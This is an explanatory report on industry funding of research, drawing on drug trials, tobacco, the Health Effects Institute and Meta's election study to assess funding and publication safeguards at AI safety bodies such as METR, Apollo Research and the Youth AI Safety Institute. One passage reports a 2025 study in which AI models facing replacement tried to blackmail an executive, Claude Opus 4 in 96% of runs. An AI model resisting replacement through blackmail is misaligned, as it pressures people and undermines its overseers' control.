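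Companies also have good reason to test drugs they expect to work, so part of the 27% may reflect sensible choices about what to develop. The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* avoids some of this problem by comparing only trials with industry money, 409 in total. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with other funders as well. Here too, the difference may arise because companies chose to fund trials of their most promising drugs alone.

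The size of the effect varies a lot between fields and measures. In nutrition research, *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded studies. A 2007 analysis of nutrition articles found that full industry funding multiplied the odds of a favourable conclusion about sevenfold. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the Cochrane figures to AI.

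In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry funding and research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors and found that companies tended to favour work on things they could sell. Seven drew on companies' internal documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences. In a separate study of projects funded by food companies, Fabbri found that 40% dealt with physical activity and only about 10% with highly processed food. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but research on it is much less threatening to companies that sell processed food than research on their products.

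*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several authors who found no significant distortion of academic agendas from the commercialisation of research. It also notes that much of the evidence on both sides comes from surveys, interviews and case studies. Scientists may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic, so asking them can't settle whether industry distorts academic agendas.

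### The tobacco industry's research committee

Tobacco companies' internal documents show how a funder can steer a field. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and demand for cigarettes had fallen, American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would always cooperate with those who protected public health. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, promised to support independent scientists and had distinguished researchers as advisers.

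By 1986, the tobacco industry claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. The lawyers preferred basic research on cancer or studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds.

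Much of this research was good science, which made it more useful to the companies. In a 1990 cigarette trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. An expert who read the 2,600 papers one at a time might have found little wrong with them, because the distortion was in which studies the council funded and which it refused.

The public learned how the council worked only because smokers and governments sued. Lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of internal documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. No court has forced AI companies to publish anything comparable about their grants, so outsiders can't tell whether similar behaviour has happened.

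Unlike the tobacco companies, which steered scientists away from the main danger of their product, the AI Safety Fund requested research on some of the worst dangers of its funders' products. A better question for AI is whether companies fund research on some dangers while avoiding research on others.

### How much AI research do companies pay for?

The best-known estimates are several years old. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of leading AI conference papers with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The second figure matters more for research on advanced AI because it means universities had almost stopped building the kind of system they wanted to study.

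Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found enough information on 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a company grant or award at some point. Among those who had written about AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%).

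These numbers are easy to overstate. If none of the other 118 professors had taken company money, the overall figure would be 29%. A small award ten years earlier counts as much as a large current grant, and these four universities attract more company money than most. The 58% is also nearly the same as the share of AI professors in general (48 out of 83), so these figures don't suggest that companies singled out the ethicists.

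More recent counts differ widely because they measure different things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted papers whose acknowledgements name company funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted language-processing papers with at least one company author. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) did the same for scientific papers that refer to foundation models.

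| Study | Sample | Tie to a company | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Funding named in the paper | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 papers on language processing, 2000–2024 | Company author | 28% overall, over a third in 2024 |
| Trišović and Sivaloganathan | 104,226 papers that refer to foundation models, 2018–2025 | Company author | In computer science, 19% in 2018–2022 and 9% in 2023–2025 |

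Industry's share of AI papers fell in the third sample, partly because that sample includes many recent papers by scientists who use AI without developing it. Companies may also be publishing less of what they learn. But company-funded papers still get a lot of attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of them were highly cited between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

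None of these counts shows a funding effect. They show how many papers could have one.

### Which risks do companies study?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. If half of a paper's authors worked for OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

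The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI could do harm once in use. They found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these areas.

Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by the companies. Dividing their counts by each group's total number of papers gives a more complicated picture.

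| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
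| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without them, the companies' rate would be slightly higher. The difference in medicine has an innocent explanation, since several of these universities have medical schools and the companies don't. The difference in misinformation is harder to explain innocently, because chatbots can produce misinformation in large quantities. Companies did relatively more work on false statements and coding errors, which are dangerous to users but also make a product harder to sell. This is consistent with companies studying the problems their customers complain about.

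Almost no researchers at companies or universities studied persuasion, and none of the papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. The gap was just as large among university researchers, so company control of research can't fully explain it.

The study has several limits. Its keyword search misses papers that discuss a risk in other words. Its sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests when they release a model. Most importantly, it compares company employees with university staff, many of whom take company money themselves. It therefore provides evidence about in-house research, but little evidence about how a grant affects an independent scientist.

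*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers the release documents that Strauss and colleagues left out. It checks 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

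Unlike the paper counts, the study by Reuel and colleagues also included interviews with developers. The interviews showed that disclosures about matters such as costs and labour got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or were legally required. This is direct evidence of a commercial motive, although it concerns what companies report about their own models.

### Do grants and computing credits steer outsiders?

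Social media research, which some of the same companies fund, is the closest parallel with good data on scientists outside the companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles revealed a tie to readers.

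The company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users' behaviour, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. There were almost twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but each received about half as many citations. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the company support, measured in years of funding and collaboration.

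Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that selection happened. Companies may have chosen scientists who already cared about users' behaviour, or the scientists may have changed topics to get data and money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which. They compared topics and didn't check whether company-linked papers reached results more favourable to the companies than other papers on the same topic did.

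In AI, Trišović and Sivaloganathan tested whether free computing affects which models scientists use. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect. Among papers with no identified funding or company ties, about 82% involved one. Donated hardware and time on shared supercomputers were associated with slightly more use of open-weight models.

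The form of industry support probably affects which models scientists study, because they can run any model on a donated chip but can spend a company's credits only on that company's platform. It also limits the questions they can study, since they can't examine the internal workings of a model they can reach only over the internet.

However, only 940 papers acknowledged credits. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan limited the analysis to the 61,689 papers with complete information on authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Scientists who wanted to use a closed model may also have been more likely to apply for credits.

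Cost can shape a research agenda even when the funder has no commercial motive. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It cites OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project as examples of funding that went mainly to technical work. A company or government that wants as many results as possible from a limited budget will tend to favor such work.

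### Has company money changed the findings?

Nobody has compared AI studies with and without company funding the way Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. That would take hundreds of studies that asked the same question, some funded by companies and some not. Medical researchers have run many trials of the same drugs, but AI researchers rarely repeat a study in the same form, and the model has often changed by the time anyone tries.

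There is some evidence that companies have tried to influence their own employees' conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Both cases involve employees, over whom a company has far more power than over grantees.

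Researchers can also reach different conclusions from similar numbers by changing the standard of proof. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article, Meta's researchers used a statistical threshold of 10%, looser than usual, in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A study of the 2020 US election, which Meta conducted with academics, used a stricter test. People who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 1.5%. Correcting for the number of effects tested raised that figure to 7.6%, so the study treated the effect as not significant, although it would have passed the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

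The correction was good practice, since a study that tests many effects will find some by chance. But readers who compare the two studies could think the benefits are better established than the harms.

Company researchers have published findings that could hurt their employers. In 2026, Anthropic published a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had help from AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The result was uncomfortable for Anthropic because programmers are some of its most important customers. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people in 2025 and reported that heavier users of ChatGPT felt lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may also use it more.

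In another 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at a fictional firm that planned to replace them. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tied for the worst result in one test, trying to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs.

These examples show that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable, but not how often they do suppress it, because outsiders see only the studies that the company agreed to publish. In 2021, former Meta employee Frances Haugen leaked research in which the company's staff had found that Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. A review of Meta's published research would have missed that finding.

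### How well does the comparison with medicine work?

Some lessons from medicine almost certainly apply to AI. A scientist who needs another grant has the same reasons to avoid annoying the funder in either field. Sponsors can choose an easy comparison for an AI model as they can for a drug, for example by testing a new safeguard only against attacks it was built to stop. High technical standards don't remove the problem. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that since 2018, papers with company authors at five AI conferences have documented their methods better than purely academic papers. The Cochrane review found something similar in sponsored drug trials, which still produced more favourable results.

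A drug company nearly always wants studies to show that its drug works and is safe, whereas an AI company's interests are less clear. Evidence that a model can find serious weaknesses in software is alarming, but it also shows customers that the model is very capable. The blackmail study made Claude look bad, but it also supported Anthropic's long-standing argument that the world needs more safety research. Anyone measuring a funding effect in AI would have to decide beforehand which findings count as favourable, and people would disagree about the choice.

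Philanthropists' fears of an AI catastrophe complicate the comparison further because they can influence which projects get grants, as Jaan Tallinn's fears seem to. Strauss and colleagues partly blame this concern and commercial incentives for the shortage of research on everyday harms. If they are right, company and philanthropic money could bias the choice of questions in the same direction, and a comparison between the two would show no effect.

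Outsiders can also check some AI research quickly. If a company-funded team reports that a safeguard stops a certain kind of attack on a public model, other researchers can try the attack the same day. Distorted results should therefore be rarer in such work than in drug trials, which take years to repeat. Outsiders can't run these checks on research that uses unreleased models or private records of what users do. Bias would be hardest to detect in that research, which provides much of the evidence on jobs, mental health and the most dangerous capabilities.

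### What company money makes possible

If companies didn't fund this research, often nobody would do it, though critics sometimes compare it with the same work paid for by a neutral funder. Only the developer can run an experiment on an unreleased model, and Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report reliably on where their training data came from or what their infrastructure costs. The people who understand the largest models best also tend to work for the companies that build them.

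Trišović and Sivaloganathan found signs that this expertise helps outsiders. Papers with a company co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on an AI model, from a base of about 13%. The difference remained after they accounted for funding, computing support and model size, so company scientists may contribute practical knowledge that money can't easily replace. Or they may simply join more ambitious projects. Outside computer science, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

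Company money may pay for research that might not otherwise exist. That is often a good reason to accept it, but it doesn't show that the money is harmless, since the tobacco council also funded research of this kind. A limited number of people can do good research on advanced AI, and a scientist who spends three years on a company's question can't spend them on another. The loss is small if the scientist had no other funding, but large if the grant drew them away from a topic that no company would support.

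## Which safeguards protect researchers from their funders?

The tobacco companies promised to support independent science, but their lawyers often decided who got the money. A promise of independence depends on the funder keeping it, so safeguards work better if they take a decision away from the funder, or at least make interference visible.

There are eight main ones:

- Pooled money: a company that dislikes a study can't cut off its authors without abandoning everything else the fund supports.
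- A limit on any one donor's share: if nobody supplies more than a tenth of the budget, a research group can lose its angriest donor and keep nearly all its staff.
- Money committed for years ahead: if donors sign overlapping three-year pledges, only about a third of the budget comes up for renewal in any year, and the group has time to replace a donor who leaves.
- An outside administrator: an organisation that the donors don't control holds the money, runs the competition and pays the researchers.
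- Separate committees: one committee chooses the projects and another judges the results, because people who picked a project have a reason to think it went well.
- A guaranteed right to publish: the funder may get a fixed period to read a draft and point out trade secrets or dangerous details, but has no power to block the paper.
- Disclosure: readers learn who paid, how much they paid and what they were entitled to see or change.
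- Permanent access to models: researchers can download the model, or the company signs a contract that stops it from cutting them off after a critical report.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. A group could cap each donor at 10% of its budget, but if twenty Anthropic employees each gave 2%, 40% of its money would still depend on one company's share price. A fund can also lose its outside administrator, as the AI Safety Fund did in 2025.

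The right to publish matters most when a result is bad for the funder's sales, and scientific skill can't make up for its absence. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare a thyroid drug with cheaper versions, under a contract with the drug's maker that required the company's written consent to publish. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well. The company attacked her methods, although she had done the study properly. In 1995 she withdrew an article that a journal had already accepted, because the university would not defend her if the company sued. The article appeared in 1997.

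### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that studies air pollution, has combined several of these safeguards for more than 40 years. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating vehicle exhaust, and the agency and the carmakers did not trust each other's research on the health effects of exhaust. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay for a shared institute, which opened in 1980. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate.

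The EPA and the vehicle industry typically contribute about equally to the Health Effects Institute, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a GAO review for Congress, reports that the industry's half came from 24 vehicle and engine makers by that year. The balance is useful because the two sides often hope for different answers. If a pollutant turns out to be harmless, carmakers save money, but the EPA has a harder time defending its rules in court. Each side therefore has a reason to check that the institute isn't favouring the other. But if either side withdrew, the institute would lose about half its core budget.

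At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), the sponsors' formal influence ends once the board is chosen. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on who joins it. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors to approve the members, as HEI explained in a presentation to the US National Academies. The Research Committee chooses all the studies by competition. The Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing the studies, examines the finished work and writes a commentary on it. HEI publishes every result, positive or negative, with the commentary.

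Suppose a study finds that a new diesel fuel slightly raises the risk of asthma. The carmakers can't stop the report, and if the scientists exaggerate the finding, the Review Committee will point it out in the same volume. To distort the result, a sponsor would have to influence both committees, and sponsors don't choose the members of either.

The Health Effects Institute needs the industry's knowledge, for example about which engines will be on the road in ten years. Its conflict-of-interest policy allows sponsors' employees to sit on advisory groups, such as its committee on emerging technologies and fuels, but only because these groups have no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. The same division would suit AI research, where company staff know things about unreleased models that outsiders need to hear, but shouldn't choose who tests those models.

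### The Six Cities test

HEI's hardest test began with a study it had not commissioned. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they allowed for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26% higher than in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. Death rates rose most consistently with levels of fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs and come partly from vehicles and power stations.

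In 1997 the EPA relied on this Harvard study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups expected the limits to cost them billions of dollars and demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Both positions were reasonable, but without the data nobody outside the team could check the study.

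Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI ran a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential records and did not have to release them to anyone else. It first compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found a programming error that had left out a small part of the follow-up period. Correcting the error raised the difference between the two cities from 26% to 28%.

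Krewski's team then tried to overturn the result by using different statistical models and testing whether something other than pollution, such as people's jobs or the local climate, could explain the deaths. The link remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society's data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with more deaths, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to particles alone. HEI published all of this in 2000, together with an independent commentary.

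The result of the reanalysis was bad for the vehicle makers that supplied half of HEI's core money, and HEI published it anyway. That is much stronger evidence of independence than a mission statement, but it is only one case. The reanalysis also used Harvard's data, so it could not correct any flaw in how the original scientists recruited people or measured the air.

The independent check did not end the argument. A committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the data in 2013, and in 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed restricting its use of studies whose data were not public. Good safeguards can persuade people who are willing to accept an unwelcome answer, but some people who demand an independent check mainly want a different result.

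HEI also had an advantage that AI research bodies usually lack. The carmakers knew the EPA would regulate them whatever they did, so they gained something by accepting research they could not control. An AI company that faces no such regulator gives up more by signing the same terms. But HEI's method would transfer well. Anthropic and OpenAI hold private records of how people use their chatbots, and a trusted body could check claims about jobs or mental health against those records without publishing anyone's conversations.

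### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, then called Facebook, tried a different arrangement for a study of how its platforms affected the 2020 US presidential election. It approached two political communication scholars, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who recruited 15 other academics. Meta's researchers worked with them and handled the raw data.

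The terms were unusually strict for a company. According to Facebook (2020), the researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access journals and get explicit consent from the people they studied. The company also planned to release data without users' identities and invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment on it publicly. It funded the research but did not pay the academics, who had final say over the papers' content. It could check drafts for breaches of privacy or of its legal obligations, but it could not block a paper because it disliked the findings.

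The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw the newest posts first instead of the posts that Meta's algorithm picked for them. In another, researchers removed posts that friends had reshared. Neither change made people less polarised. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

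Wagner gave a more qualified verdict in *Science*, calling the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical but describing the arrangement as "independence by permission" from Meta. He explained how he had reached that view in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He argued that the work was trustworthy but that companies and universities should not use the project as a model. According to a summary of his report in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, Meta had mostly kept its promises.

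Wagner's main complaint was about the agenda. He says Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters*, he says someone could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines say that Facebook didn't need new regulations. Meta may have had practical reasons for the order, but it affected what people learned. The project's paper on political advertising, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), came out as a working paper in May 2025, nearly two years after the first results and after another presidential election.

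Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues raised a more damaging objection in a letter to *Science* in September 2024. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around election day to reduce untrustworthy news. The changes began in the middle of the experiments, which ran from late September to late December. They estimated that views of misinformation had fallen by about a quarter while the normal algorithm was out of use.

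This affects how people should read the experiment, even though Meta assigned users to the two feeds at random. Suppose the normal algorithm shows a user ten untrustworthy posts a week and the newest-first feed shows eight. An experiment would show that the algorithm is worse. If emergency changes cut the algorithm's number to six, the same experiment would show that it is better. Both results would be correct, but the second would describe an algorithm that Meta used only for a few months. The published experiment showed that people saw more untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed.

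Andrew Guess and the other authors stood by their findings. They had compared the two feeds as they existed during the election, and had acknowledged in their paper that a different algorithm could have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a weaker defence of anyone who used the results to reassure the public about Facebook's normal feed, because readers couldn't learn from a general warning about other algorithms that Meta had changed this one during the experiment.

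The right to publish, advance registration and an observer could not solve this problem, because Meta still controlled the feed the academics were studying. A better contract would have required Meta to log every relevant change to the feed and give the researchers the log before they wrote their conclusions. AI researchers need the same protection, because a company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. A study of the chatbot's effects on lonely people would then average the results for two different products.

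### METR and the companies it evaluates

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has reviewed private information from several frontier developers, so these companies could affect its work even if they paid it nothing.

METR runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept gifts from frontier developers' employees, or at their direction, according to its funding page. It does make significant use of free tokens from AI companies in evaluations, research and engineering, whose dollar value the page doesn't give.

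METR's rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an undated appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half its funding. Under that rule, nearly half of METR's budget could have come from people whose shares lost value when METR criticised their employer. The current ban costs METR more than it would have a few years ago, because Anthropic's listing has made many employees rich and METR has to compete with AI companies for staff.

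The ban stops a frontier developer's junior engineer from donating to METR but apparently allows donations from an early investor with a much larger stake. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences and through Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic. Their gifts don't give Anthropic a say in METR's work, and METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

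Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any grant or investment from the same company outside the contract. Staff with a financial interest in a company have to stay out of that company's evaluation.

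The argument for charging is that developers should pay for checks on their own products, and that evaluators who rely on charity may run out of money. Accountants already work this way, but a client can hire a more lenient firm the next year. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, so a tough audit would have put both at risk. Apollo's refusal of side payments addresses the conflict created by other work, but not the risk that a client will switch to a more lenient evaluator.

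The rule is harder to apply to pooled money. Apollo won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include OpenAI, and has evaluated OpenAI's models. The policy may allow this because the grant came from the fund rather than from OpenAI. But the companies' own association now manages the fund, so Apollo should explain how it treats such grants.

### Who can stop METR from publishing?

Even when METR refuses a company's money, the company can restrict what METR publishes about the material it shares. In spring 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review. Anthropic could also veto publication, according to the appendix of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

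Anthropic removed nothing from METR's (2026) review, although much of it was critical. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The lowest chance employees could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic had also counted one employee as a "no" who never directly answered the question.

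Anthropic helped by letting METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. METR also published its original criticisms next to a version updated to reflect corrections it expected from Anthropic, so readers could see what the company had got wrong at first. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

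In the next large review, from August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, data on computing and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the report, but METR could reveal how much access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material.

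METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. It also wrote that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

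Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep some of the evidence secret, but Anthropic alone decided how much. A third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could read the full report and confirm that each redaction protected a real secret and not the company's reputation.

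The episode also gives little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a report that threatened its sales. METR published two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors may have liked hearing that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

METR's access to models is no more secure than its right to publish. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, quotes METR as calling for formal commitments to give outside evaluators access, which METR did not have at the time. METR's record of evaluations suggests that a lack of permission limits which models it can evaluate. The only three evaluations METR marks as having no company involvement are of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download without permission. METR evaluated the leading American models in partnership with the companies.

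### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for rating films and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute tests how AI products such as chatbots and toys affect children. Its initial funding is $20 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by the Colorado television station KRDO.

Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers among the funders of the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute acknowledges that it tests products made by some of its funders. It claims sole responsibility for its standards, research and evaluations, and complete editorial independence.

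John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was sceptical. He quoted the institute's account of its funders and questioned the credentials of Bruce Reed, one of its leading figures, who had helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Gruber (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, the order had accomplished "absolutely nothing". His complaint concerns Reed's record and is not evidence that a funder has interfered.

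The financial objection is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI can point to the institute as a sign that they take children's safety seriously, whatever it later finds. Common Sense Media already had close dealings with OpenAI. In January 2026 the two dropped competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI and backed a joint one. Common Sense Media has to keep three relationships separate, since it negotiates laws with OpenAI, takes money from the foundation that controls the company and rates its chatbot.

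Geoffrey Fowler, a former technology columnist who now leads the institute's public engagement, writes in *What is AI doing to our kids* that companies may not like what the institute reports, but many families and teachers will keep rejecting AI unless they can trust independent tests. This gives companies a believable motive for paying, since a respected rating could help them sell to schools, but only if their products rate well.

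Common Sense Media's earlier ratings don't show obvious favouritism. It rated two chatbots made by the institute's backers, calling ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Google's Gemini for schools was also "high risk", and xAI's Grok was "unacceptable". Ratings like these are a useful baseline because Common Sense Media made them before it launched the institute. If the funders' products improve faster than their competitors' in the institute's tests, outsiders should ask to see the test data.

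The institute's parent, Common Sense Media, could probably survive losing a donor because it gets only about half its funding from philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*. The institute might be more vulnerable. It has named its main funders but not how much each gives or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic supplies 2% of its budget or 40%. Publishing those figures, and the clauses on who sees a rating before release, would answer much more of the objection than repeating that the institute is independent.

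### How the AI initiatives compare

The table compares the main bodies that study or test advanced AI against the eight safeguards. "Yes" means the body has a published rule or arrangement, which may not be followed in practice. "Partly" means it has a weaker version. "Not public" means the body's main public documents don't show whether it has the safeguard.

METR's entry for publication is "Partly" because it can write freely about models that anyone can download, but it needed Anthropic's clearance for both reviews. Its entry for donor limits is also "Partly" because it bars donations from AI companies and their employees but has announced no limit on donations from anyone else. The Alignment Project separates the experts who help applicants from the panel that judges them, but it has no second committee to review finished research. Resolution, the new alignment non-profit, does badly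 on pooling because it has a single funder, although the size of its grant is public.

| Body | Pooled money | Limit on one donor | Multi-year money | Outside administrator | Separate committees | Right to publish | Donors and sums disclosed | Permanent model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yes | Not public | Not public | Partly | Not public | Partly | Partly | Not public |
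| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Not public | Yes | No | Not public | Not public | Partly | Not public |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes | Not public | No | No, since 2025 | Not public | Partly | Partly | No |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Not public | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic Institute | No | No | Not public | No | Not public | Not public | Partly | Not public |
| DeepMind Institute | No | No | Not public | No | Not public | Not public | Partly | Not public |
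| Resolution | No | No | Not public | Partly | Not public | Not public | Yes | Not public |
| METR | Yes | Partly | Not public | Yes | Not public | Partly | Partly | No |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Yes | Not public | Not public | Yes | Not public | Yes, by its own account | Partly | Not public |

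## Do these initiatives change what AI companies do?

A research body can have every safeguard in the table and still not change how anyone builds AI. Its proposals can do that only if they reach the people who decide what to train, test and release.

A proposal from these initiatives can change what AI companies do in three ways. A company can adopt it voluntarily, for instance by adding a recommended test to its own procedures. This is usually the quickest route, but the company can change its mind. Several companies can turn the proposal into an industry standard, with an agreed way of checking who meets it, but the standard covers only the companies that join. Or a legislature can make it law, which is slow but also binds companies that would rather not take part.

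### How to tell influence from coincidence

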